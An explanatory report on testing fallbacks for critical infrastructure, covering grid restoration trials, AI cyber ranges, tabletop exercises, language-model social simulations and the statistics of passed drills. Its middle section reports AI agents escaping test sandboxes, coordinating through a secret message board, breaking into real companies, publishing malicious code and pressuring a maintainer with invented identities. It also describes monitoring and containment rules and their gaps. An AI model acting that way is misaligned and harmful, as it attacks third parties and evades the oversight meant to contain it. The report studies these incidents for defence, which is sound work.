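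The participants worked on live 13.2-kilovolt lines. In E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, programme manager Walter Weiss says he pushed the seven research projects on trial until he found their limits. One problem he wanted them to solve was that an attacked grid might show that a substation has power when it doesn't, so nobody would think to restore it (DARPA, 2021). One group therefore tested sensors and network monitoring that could still inform operators when the grid and its communications were down (T&D World).

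The trials also exposed weaknesses in the tools. Tim Yardley, whose team at the University of Illinois built the test environment, said some tools were "making assumptions that likely wouldn't hold in a real grid restoration emergency" (Information Trust Institute, *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*). The developers might not have discovered this in a laboratory built on the same assumptions.

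By October 2020 the test grid consisted of miniature substations that worked like real ones but had extra safeguards for their operators. Power passed from one mock utility to the next until the whole grid was running. Tests like this give strong evidence about whether a tool works on live equipment under attack, but much weaker evidence that the United States could meet the seven-day goal, because a small island grid doesn't have thousands of substations, millions of customers or a shortage of repair crews.

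### What GridEx can find

GridEx, an exercise held every two years, involves far more organisations but doesn't cut anybody's power. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, runs it through its information-sharing centre. The latest exercise, GridEx VIII, was held on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise on 20 November. More than 370 organisations tested their emergency plans at the same time, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the scenario combined a sporting event, drones and military threats.

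NERC published its lessons-learned report on 2 March 2026, with observations and recommendations for electricity companies, the government and other sectors. The attendance figure measures how widely companies practise, but not how well their equipment would work. A company would discover that a generator won't start only if it happened to test the generator during the exercise.

Discussion can still uncover serious problems. After the previous GridEx exercise, in 2023, the tabletop participants recommended exploring ways to maintain voice and data communications and improving coordination between government and industry (Daily Energy Insider). About a year and a half later, voice links failed at power stations and distribution companies during the Iberian blackout. The participants had identified the right kind of weakness, although on another continent. But finding the specific equipment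 that will fail, such as a phone with a flat battery, requires a test that actually cuts the power.

### AI agents as the attacker

Companies have long hired experts to attack their networks, but experts are expensive and remember the network when they repeat an attack. An AI agent can start each attack with no memory of earlier ones. The tester gives a model a computer inside the simulated network, a goal, and software that runs its commands and returns the results. The model uses each result to choose its next command until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The tester then resets the network and starts again.

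The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, which it did in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

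A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version had completed both ranges by May.

| Date (2026) | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
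|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In its April report, AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

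Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, was meant to be much harder. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it had stronger defences and that the designers hadn't planted a route for the attacker to find. Both Astra models solved it, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

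The result has several limits. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and had disabled the models' own safeguards. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said many companies' networks may be less secure than the simulated one (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

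The missing defenders could matter a great deal, because a range without them doesn't test whether a model can evade detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate set of tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

Ranges can also go out of date quickly. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AI may also make ranges faster to build. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents join computers with publicly known weaknesses into larger networks. The system produced 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack routes. Models that broke into the first computer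 often failed to carry the attack further. But each range has only one route from start to finish, so it is a poor test of how well an attacker chooses among many routes.

### Scoring the recovery

AISI's ranges measure how far an attacker gets. A hospital also needs to know how many patients it could treat during the attack and how soon it could return to normal. The two scores may disagree. Suppose the hospital lets an AI agent attack a copy of its systems twice, while staff try to restore them:

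| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the attacker completes | 32 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| What happens to the backups | The offline copy survives | The attacker deletes every copy it can reach, and there is no offline copy |
| Triage during the outage | 60% of normal for 12 hours | None for 6 hours, then 75% for 72 hours |
| Lost hours of full service | 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 | 6 × 1 + 72 × 0.25 = 24 |

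The attacker gets further the first time, but the hospital loses five times as much service the second time. The hospital should therefore keep the simulation running after the intrusion succeeds, until staff have rebuilt the systems and checked the records. Staff should also note when they detected the attack, when they isolated the affected computers, and how many hours of entries they lost.

The 60% and 75% figures can't come from the range, because it contains no patients. The hospital has to run a separate drill to measure how fast nurses work by hand, then combine the results with those from the range. RADICS came closer to testing everything together, since operators restored a working grid while the attack continued.

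AISI has said since April that it plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, which would show whether defenders can stop an attack. Haigh's advice after Zero Energy goes further. He wants organisations to be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while critical services keep running. Testing this would need a range that includes such services and people whose job is to restore them.

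### When a test reaches real systems

An AI skilled enough to attack a cyber range may also be able to escape it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models found flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

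OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. Their 91-page analysis describes how the agents worked together through a secret message board, according to Fortune (2026). METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The commissioned work covered only 7 to 13 July, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack first appeared in May. Outsiders therefore depend much more on OpenAI's own account for the earlier weeks.

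OpenAI blamed the incident as much on alignment (the agents' behaviour) as on security (the barriers around them). Its technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe (OpenAI). The research environment had weaker protection than the products, even though it contained a more dangerous model.

The incident led other developers to check their own tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, because a partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In one case the model published a malicious software package, which reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the affected organisations learned of the break-in only when Anthropic told them. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*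 (2026) reports that Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after a similar error in testing.

OpenAI had a similar accident in a test by the evaluation company Irregular. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked that website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that, according to Irregular, all of its customers' public disclosures traced back to one flawed scenario. This is a common-cause failure, since developers who seemed to be running separate tests were using the same scenario.

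AISI had deliberately connected its own agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, some aimed at real people. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

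Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. Anthropic's rate was far lower, at three cases in 141,000 runs, but most of those runs presumably had no open connection to the internet. How often an agent leaves a test depends on the model, the difficulty of the task and the available ways out. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't solve them without going beyond the rules.

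AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself.

### Keeping the next test inside

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each paused some of their tests and changed their rules before resuming. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describe the companies' measures, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's. On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises.

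| | Isolation | Monitoring | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (August) | Stronger separation of untrusted code; tighter network limits; fewer shared services | Automated checks during the run; aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes | Staff pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes |
| Anthropic (August) | – | A program that recognises escape attempts and unexpected internet access | Blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
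| AISI (October) | Tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify | Real-time monitoring of each test | Monitoring can block actions outside the task |
| US agencies (October, voluntary) | Access only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway | Decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits | Shutdown policies that also cover failed monitors; checks before restarting |

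OpenAI's rule could allow a dangerous run to continue for an hour even if everyone follows it. Staff needed two and a half hours to stop a run in September, which suggests that the delay could be longer. Anthropic's method is faster because it acts before the command runs. Its value depends on how often it misses an escape or ends a legitimate test. Monitoring also requires more computing. OpenAI estimates that its own system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

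The 499 signatories of an open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want developers and testers to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default (InfoCom). They also want an international body to set standards for containment, and public reports when containment fails. Disconnection makes a test less realistic, since a human attacker can look things up and download tools, but testers can copy many of those tools into the range beforehand. A monitored gateway is more convenient, but it gives the model another target to attack. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a service that supplied software to the isolated machines.

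A hospital that wants an AI agent to attack a copy of its systems could follow the same rules on a smaller scale. It should build the copy on separate machines with no outside connection, replace real patients' records and passwords with invented ones, and have someone who can cut the power watch the test. If it hires a testing company, it should ask for a record of how each test was set up. SC Media's commentary recommends this so that a customer can check months later whether a newly discovered mistake affected its tests.

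AISI ran the Zero Energy range without internet access. A setup mistake in the range made the result harder to interpret, but it couldn't have let the models reach anyone outside.

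## What can exercises and simulated populations show about how people would respond?

Researchers study officials with tabletop exercises and the public with simulated populations. They use these methods for questions that a cyber range can't answer because it contains no people, such as whether officials would agree on a shutdown, whether nurses would come to work during one, or whether shoppers would empty the shelves. Both methods cost little and harm nobody, but it is hard to check whether real people would behave the same way.

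### Two hours as the president's advisers

In October 2025, RAND published the results of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it had run four times that year. RAND designed it as a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. They play the department heads who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

In the first of two turns, somebody has attacked driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computers and have begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

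In the first turn, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move forces to forestall action against Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States couldn't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Participants in all four runs therefore suggested investing in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

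Every group wanted to switch off machines that the attack might have infected, but RAND reports that participants doubted the government could do this. Officials would need to know which machines are in use and reach the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some participants thought each machine would need a physical off switch, since an intruder might disable a software switch.

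In the second turn, all four groups discussed backup systems for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. They expected the agents to have damaged the existing systems too badly to recover easily. Participants raised secure communications in only one run, pointing out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone network. Yet every group had recommended a response that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and the public.

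Two groups discussed what the public might do. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others replied that civilians might destroy equipment needed for the response. Neither group reached agreement.

### Why four runs don't give a probability

RAND designed the exercise to find out what decision-makers would want to know, and which tools and plans they lack. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or whether a response would work. The designers decided that the agents would spread worldwide, which probably helps explain why many participants thought them nearly impossible to stop.

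The runs are also weak evidence of how officials in general would respond. Even if RAND had drawn its groups at random from everyone who might hold these jobs, four requests for backups in four runs would be consistent with as few as 47% of such groups making the request, since at that rate all four would do so about 5% of the time. RAND instead chose people for their work on AI or national security, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from research organisations, not current or former officials. It also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

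RAND plans further runs in which participants may be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. RAND could make this a controlled experiment by giving working backups to a random half of the groups and comparing the decisions of the two halves. That would test Gruetzemacher's expectation that leaders will act more readily if they know the country can cope. The results would still come from people playing a game, who don't have to face the families of patients harmed by a shutdown.

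Exercises can also lead to written procedures. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with companies and other agencies on AI security incidents. It drew on them to write a playbook for sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025.

### Simulating a crowd with fixed rules

Participants in a tabletop exercise have to guess what the public will do. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025), a university emergency planner complains that such exercises deal with "a kind of blank human", who behaves like everyone else. Agent-based models instead simulate many people, who can each follow different rules.

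The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model of this kind in 1978, using riots as his example. It also works for hoarding. Suppose 100 households hear that the water supply may fail. One buys extra bottles immediately, another does so after seeing one household buy, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up hoarding. But if the household that was waiting for one other buyer waits for two instead, the first household buys extra bottles and nobody follows.

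A survey would find almost no difference between these two towns. The model shows that a tiny difference can matter, but it can't forecast hoarding in a real town unless somebody has measured how people there react to one another.

Economists have used agent-based models to test stock market trading halts, also called circuit breakers. Some simulated traders buy when a share costs less than they think it is worth, others sell because the price is falling, and the program matches their orders to set the next price. The researcher then runs the same market with and without a halt. In 2013, Paul Brewer, Jaksa Cvitanić and Charles Plott studied a simulated market hit by one very large order. They compared keeping orders open for a minimum time, stopping trading for a while, and switching temporarily to periodic auctions. The auctions seemed to help most.

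Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can check whether simulated prices jump and settle as real prices do. But a model can pass this check and still leave out important behaviour. Chinese traders seem to have rushed to sell before a trading halt in January 2016, and simulated traders can't do this if they don't know that a halt is approaching.

### One hour in a simulated town

Fixed rules cope poorly with a confusing announcement or a rumour from a cousin, because the researcher would have to write a rule for every message. Some researchers therefore let language models play the people. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe a platform that can use fixed rules, language models or a mixture. It repeats the same few steps for every unit of simulated time. In an invented town where card payments have failed, one hour might go like this:

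1. State: the program holds the facts about the town. Payments have been down for three hours, the shop has 200 loaves, and household 57 has $20 in cash and food for two days.
2. Observation: the program selects what each household can see. Household 57 sees a long queue and a neighbour's message that the bank has lost everyone's savings. It hasn't seen the official announcement.
3. Decision: under a fixed rule, the household might buy double whenever the queue exceeds 20 people. A language model instead reads a description of the household, what it can see and what it did recently. It then chooses an action, such as buying bread or forwarding the message, and gives a reason.
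4. Update: the program subtracts the bread and the cash, lengthens the queue and delivers the forwarded message. It records everything and starts the next hour.

Write E for the state of the town at hour t, p for a household's characteristics, o for what it observes and m for its memory. Then:

- the household's decision = f(p, o, m);
- the next state = g(E, all decisions).

Replacing a rule with a language model changes only f. The researcher still has to write g, which determines how much bread is left and who receives which message.

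The platform can also replay the first three hours exactly and then split the run in two. The government announces in one branch that it is refilling the cash machines and says nothing in the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute any later difference between the branches to the intervention alone, but some of it could be chance if the language model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. A researcher should therefore run both branches many times and compare the averages.

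### Emptying a stadium

Li, Das and Shirado tried to make such a simulation useful to emergency planners. For 16 months they worked with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly with five of its members: a senior director responsible for disaster recovery, another responsible for the university's reputation, the director of social media, and two emergency specialists. The researchers built five versions of the simulation and showed each to members of the team.

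| Version | Simulated people | The team's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 students discussing a lockdown online | Doubted its value, because nobody could check it |
| 2 | 500 students leaving a graduation ceremony | Pointed out missing aisles, volunteers and people with disabilities |
| 3 | 3,000 people, with those details added | Used recordings of it to train volunteers |
| 4 | About 13,000 people, including families | Judged that it matched a normal exit |
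| 5 | The same crowd during severe weather or a bomb threat | Adopted two of three proposed changes |

The first version addressed the spread of false information in an emergency, a problem the team cared about. But much of the discussion in an emergency takes place in private channels or overseas, so the team had no record to compare the simulation with. The graduation ceremony takes place every year and anyone can watch the crowd leave, so a simulation of it can be checked against what people do.

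The team's complaints about each version improved the next one. Planners who hadn't mentioned wheelchair ramps in interviews noticed at once that every simulated student walked at the same speed. The first three versions also had no families, a larger omission that became clear at the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the people there were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as students went to find them.

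In the final system, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose where each person went and wrote their messages, while ordinary rules moved them through the stadium without collisions. The researchers measured how long 80% of the crowd took to leave. In severe weather, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut this time by 23%. Moving the volunteers, which the team had considered first, made little difference. A planner then suggested a new exit behind the stage, but it helped less than the northwest one in the simulation, and the team dropped the idea.

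The team changed its training to teach volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat affects one part of the stadium. It also adopted separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The northwest exit, which had the largest measured benefit, went to a feasibility review. The team couldn't change everything by itself, because the police take command during a bomb threat.

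These are real changes in practice, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether they make anyone safer. They could check the simulation only against a normal exit, when nobody was afraid. They added families to the simulation after watching the 2025 ceremony, then compared the new version with that same ceremony. Predicting the next year's exit would be a better test.

A hospital could start the same way, by simulating an ordinary Monday in its emergency department and comparing the queues with its records. If they matched, it could remove the triage software from the simulation. But records from a day when the software was working couldn't show whether patients would wait as calmly as usual without it or leave for another hospital.

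### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Zhang and colleagues compared language models with fixed rules in ten classic agent-based models, including simulations of rumours, evacuations and markets, with 40 to 810 agents each. They ran each simulation with its original rules, then with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B making the decisions. They scored each run by how closely its results matched the average of ten runs with the original rules, where 1 is a perfect match.

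| Decisions made by | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original rules | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4o | 0.898 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.885 |

The original rules score below 1 because chance makes their own runs differ. On average, the language models score almost as well, though they do clearly worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the strategies leave no room for variation. The comparison shows that a language model can stand in for a rule, but not that either behaves like people. The original models are also famous, so the language models' training data may have included the expected results.

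One of the tests used Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. When residents simulated by a language model had the same information as Schelling's rule uses, they had all settled by step 12. When the researchers also described moving costs and each resident's patience, the residents reached the same segregated pattern at step 18. Such a delay might matter more to a planner than the final pattern, because the government has more time if a shop empties in two days rather than two hours.

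Zhang and colleagues also tested the platform against real data by simulating how opinions changed on Twitter after events in three American political movements, with 1,000 users for each movement. Language models simulated the 300 most influential users, and simple rules governed the other 700. The table shows the correlation between the simulated and real opinion curves, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

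| Movement | Best model with rules only | Best mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Abortion rights | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The mixed model did better in all three cases, though only slightly for abortion rights. Simulated users also took the same position as their real counterparts 90 to 97% of the time, but most of the real users were probably on the same side, which would make a high match rate easy to reach. The F1 scores were only 0.34 to 0.37. If F1 here gives equal weight to supporters, opponents and neutral users, a program that always guessed the majority position would score about 0.32 or 0.33. We may therefore learn little about the minority from the simulation, which matters because in Granovetter's model, whether a whole town hoards depends on a single unusual household.

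Simulations are hard to test on past events because the language model's training data may describe what happened. Zhang and colleagues report that simulated households tracked American consumer confidence from January 2020 to March 2026 better than twelve statistical methods, including during the COVID crash. But the model's training data ran to March 2026, so it could have included reports of every shock in that period. The simulation also used the previous month's official figure. A simulation of the Iberian blackout would have the same weakness if the training data included news reports of how people behaved.

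### Trying out an intervention

Planners can use a good enough simulated population to compare responses before a crisis. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for false information on social media in *PolicySim*. They trained a small language model on real Twitter posts. It correctly predicted which kind of action a user would take, such as posting or retweeting, about 66% of the time. In their test, a fifth of the simulated users posted a false claim about a gun registry, and a second program learned by trial and error how often to show each user's posts to others.

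| Method of choosing what to show | Misinformation rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptive control | 40% |
| UCB, a standard trial-and-error method | 30% |
| Epsilon-greedy, a simpler one | 26% |
| PolicySim | 24% |

These results come only from a simulation. Huang and colleagues give no margin of error, so the gap between 26% and 24% may be due to chance. They also tested the program on the same simulated users it learned from, so it may have exploited habits that real people don't have. During a payment outage, a government might want a platform to slow a rumour that the bank has lost everyone's savings. The same control would also slow a true warning that officials had wrongly labelled false.

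Hoarding involves shops, travel and online messages at the same time. Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *EconSimulacra*, combine all three in a small simulated town with 30 households, a restaurant and a shop. Their intervention was a three-day discount on pizza. They fitted this curve to the results:

daily sales = a × posts² + b × posts + c

Here "posts" is the number of messages about pizza that day. With all four language models tested, b was positive and a was negative, so more posts brought more customers at first, but each extra post added fewer than the one before, and with enough posts sales could fall. The researchers suggest that crowding put people off. When they removed the numerical "stress levels" that combined each household's hunger, tiredness, money worries and dislike of crowds, a was no longer negative. But they had partly built in this result by writing the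 stress formulas themselves.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a discount rather than a disruption. A researcher could replace the discount with a payment failure, but would need data on how real shoppers behaved during such a failure to check whether the 30 simulated households behaved similarly.

### The case against simulated societies

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that researchers too often treat convincing conversation as evidence of realistic behaviour. A language model can sound like a worried parent and still choose differently from one. Its choices may also change if someone rewords the description of the parent, and a planner could mistake that change for an effect of the policy being tested.

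Their other main objection is that a society consists of more than people talking. Prices, laws, opening hours and the algorithms that choose what people see online can matter more than anything the agents write to one another. Even the order in which agents act can change the result. Suppose a shop has 60 bottles of water, and each of 100 households buys one if the shelf is at least half full and three otherwise. If they shop one after another, 31 buy a single bottle, the next nine take three each, and one more gets the last two, so 41 households have water. If the program lets everyone decide at once, they all see a full shelf and ask for one bottle, and 60 households get water. A programmer might pick either method without noticing that it affects the result.

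Li and Tao also warn against assuming that people know about information just because it exists. A simulation in which every household learns of an outage at the start assumes that the warning system works.

Li and Tao argue that even perfect agents would behave unrealistically in an unrealistic world, and the water example supports them. They disagree with researchers who believe that sufficiently human-like agents would produce a realistic society by themselves. Others worry that writing out the rules of the simulated world would bring back the rigidity of older models. Li and Tao accept this risk, but point out that leaving the rules out only hides the assumptions in prompts and program settings. They want researchers to change one mechanism at a time, repeat each run with different random choices and reworded prompts, and publish the whole range of results.

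Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg are more pessimistic in a 2025 review. They found that in many studies, researchers judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour looked believable, and that even the most careful validation fell short. They expect language models to worsen some old problems of agent-based modelling, because nobody can easily trace why a language model made a particular choice, whereas a researcher can read a fixed rule.

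Li, Das and Shirado offer a partial reply. Their simulation helped the emergency team notice missing details and compare options, although nobody treated it as an exact forecast. This is a good reason to use such simulations to find problems, but a much weaker reason to trust a figure like 23%. A busy planner may still trust such a figure because it came from a simulation.

### Which method suits which question?

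The table gives a rough judgement for five questions about a fallback.

| Question | Tabletop exercise | Fixed rules | Language-model agents | Evidence to check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long will queues get? | Little help | Good, if arrival and service rates are known | Add little unless people change their plans | Ordinary days and drills |
| Will people hoard? | Can raise the question | Show where a small change tips the result | May suggest which messages start it | Sales during earlier shortages |
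| Will people follow instructions? | Can expose unclear authority | Must assume a rate of compliance | May reveal confusing wording | Drills; surveys after real alerts |
| How will rumours spread? | Can raise the question | Useful, if the network and rate of sharing are known | Can produce and react to new rumours | Public posts, but rarely private ones |
| Will officials order a shutdown? | Shows what they would want to know | Must assume the answer | Little evidence so far | Repeated exercises; past decisions |

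A planner can often model queues without a language model. The benefits office's backlog could be calculated from four numbers, and a simple model could add random arrivals. Language models are more promising where wording matters. For example, an office could show 1,000 simulated claimants two versions of an outage notice and see which one produces more misunderstandings. It should then show both versions to a few dozen real claimants, which is cheap and doesn't depend on whether the simulation is valid.

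No society-wide failure of AI has happened yet, so nobody has been able to validate a simulation of one against a real case. Blackouts and payment outages are the closest substitutes, but an AI failure might differ from them in some ways. For example, if AI agents were imitating officials' voices, people might have good reason to ignore a genuine instruction. In that case, a model based on past blackouts would probably predict too much compliance.

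Small outages and drills can still provide better evidence of a simulation's accuracy than most simulations have now. Before its next drill, a hospital could record its simulation's predictions of how many off-duty nurses will answer the call, how long patients will wait and how many will leave untreated. No language model can have read the results in advance, and the hospital would know by the evening how far off the predictions were.

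## How much does a passed test prove?

A successful drill shows that a backup worked once, in that day's conditions, with the people who were there. Planners want to know whether it will work in a future crisis. How much they can infer from a drill depends on what they tested, how many times, and what they left out.

### A test programme for one town

The programme below illustrates this with invented numbers for the water company in the earlier examples. It begins with a claim specific enough that a test could disprove it: "For 14 days without AI, outside networks or remote control, the company can supply every resident with at least 15 litres of safe water a day."

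This is the same 750 cubic metres a day as before. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide written with American and other partners, advises operators to also base their target on critical customers' needs. If the town's hospital uses 150 cubic metres a day, the target becomes 900.

Fourteen days is a modest aim. In its earlier guide *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged operators to be able to keep critical services running in isolation for three months. CISA wants operators to plan for weeks to months of isolation, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*.

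The company writes down its pass criteria before the first trial, so that nobody can relax them afterwards:

- Volume: 900 cubic metres every day, because an average over the fortnight could hide two dry days.
- Quality: at least 0.2 milligrams of free chlorine per litre at every tap that staff check.
- Speed: the emergency pump is running within four hours, before the storage tank empties.
- Staffing: nobody works more than 12 hours at a time or reconnects a system, even briefly.

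It then chooses the disruptions. The AI model that sets chlorine doses stops working, the company loses the internet and the phone network, and the pumps no longer respond to remote commands. In the hardest version, the power grid is also down for the first three days and a fifth of the operators are ill.

| Stage | What the company does | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Staff trace every connection to the pumps and treatment works | A controller that gets its passwords from the office network |
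| 2. Computer model | Engineers simulate 10,000 fortnights with random pump faults and demand | Low pressure on the hill; a tank that is too small |
| 3. Bench test | Engineers run spare controllers without a network, connected to a simulated pipe | A controller that stops when it can't check the time |
| 4. Crew drills | Managers call out crews without warning, 20 times in a year | Missing keys; old phone numbers; slow starts |
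| 5. One station for 14 days | Crews run the emergency station by hand | Rusted valves; too little fuel or chlorine; exhausted operators |
| 6. All ten stations for 48 hours | The company disconnects everything, and borrowed staff help to run the pumps | Dependencies that several stations share |

The cheap stages come first because they may expose a problem before the company puts customers at risk. Customers should get their normal supply throughout the live stages, and a supervisor stands ready to reconnect the equipment.

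Stage 6 is necessary because isolating only some vital systems may not identify all the dependencies, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns. If only one station is cut off, its crew might still get help from a control room that is working normally. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, lists several hidden links between office and control networks, including shared login, time and backup services (*CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, 2026). It also notes that many utilities can't physically isolate every site.

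No stage tests the whole claim. One station runs for 14 days and all ten run for two days, so the company could miss a problem that appears only after ten stations have shared the same chlorine stock for a week. A drill also takes place while the rest of the country is working normally. In a real crisis, operators would compete for fuel, chemicals and repair crews.

### What twenty successes show

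Suppose all 20 crew drills succeed. If each drill has a chance p of failing, and the drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Winkler, Smith and Fryback call the approximation the Rule of Three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because none of their first few patients came to harm.

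| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Twenty perfect drills are therefore compatible with crews failing about one time in seven. If one of the 20 had failed, the bound would be about 22%. After fixing the fault, the company would need 20 new successes to get back to 14%, not just a repeat of the failed drill.

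The company could test 300 manual pump starts in a year, but 300 fourteen-day trials would take more than 11 years. After a single successful fortnight, the upper bound on the chance of failure is still 95%, so nearly all the company's confidence has to come from understanding how the equipment works. The company also can't count the fortnight as 14 separate successes, because a station with ten days' supply of chlorine will succeed ten days in a row and then fail.

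Drills may all take place in favourable conditions. Daily Energy Insider's *FERC study looks at resources needed to recover from blackouts* describes a review of black-start generators in Texas. Regulators began the review because the winter storm of 2021 had put some of these generators out of action. Twenty successful starts in mild weather would be weak evidence that a generator would start in a storm like that.

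### Ten thousand simulated fortnights

The computer model allows far more trials. If the simulated supply never falls below the minimum in 10,000 runs, the upper bound on the chance of a shortfall is only 0.03%. But any dependency the engineers left out of the model is missing from every run.

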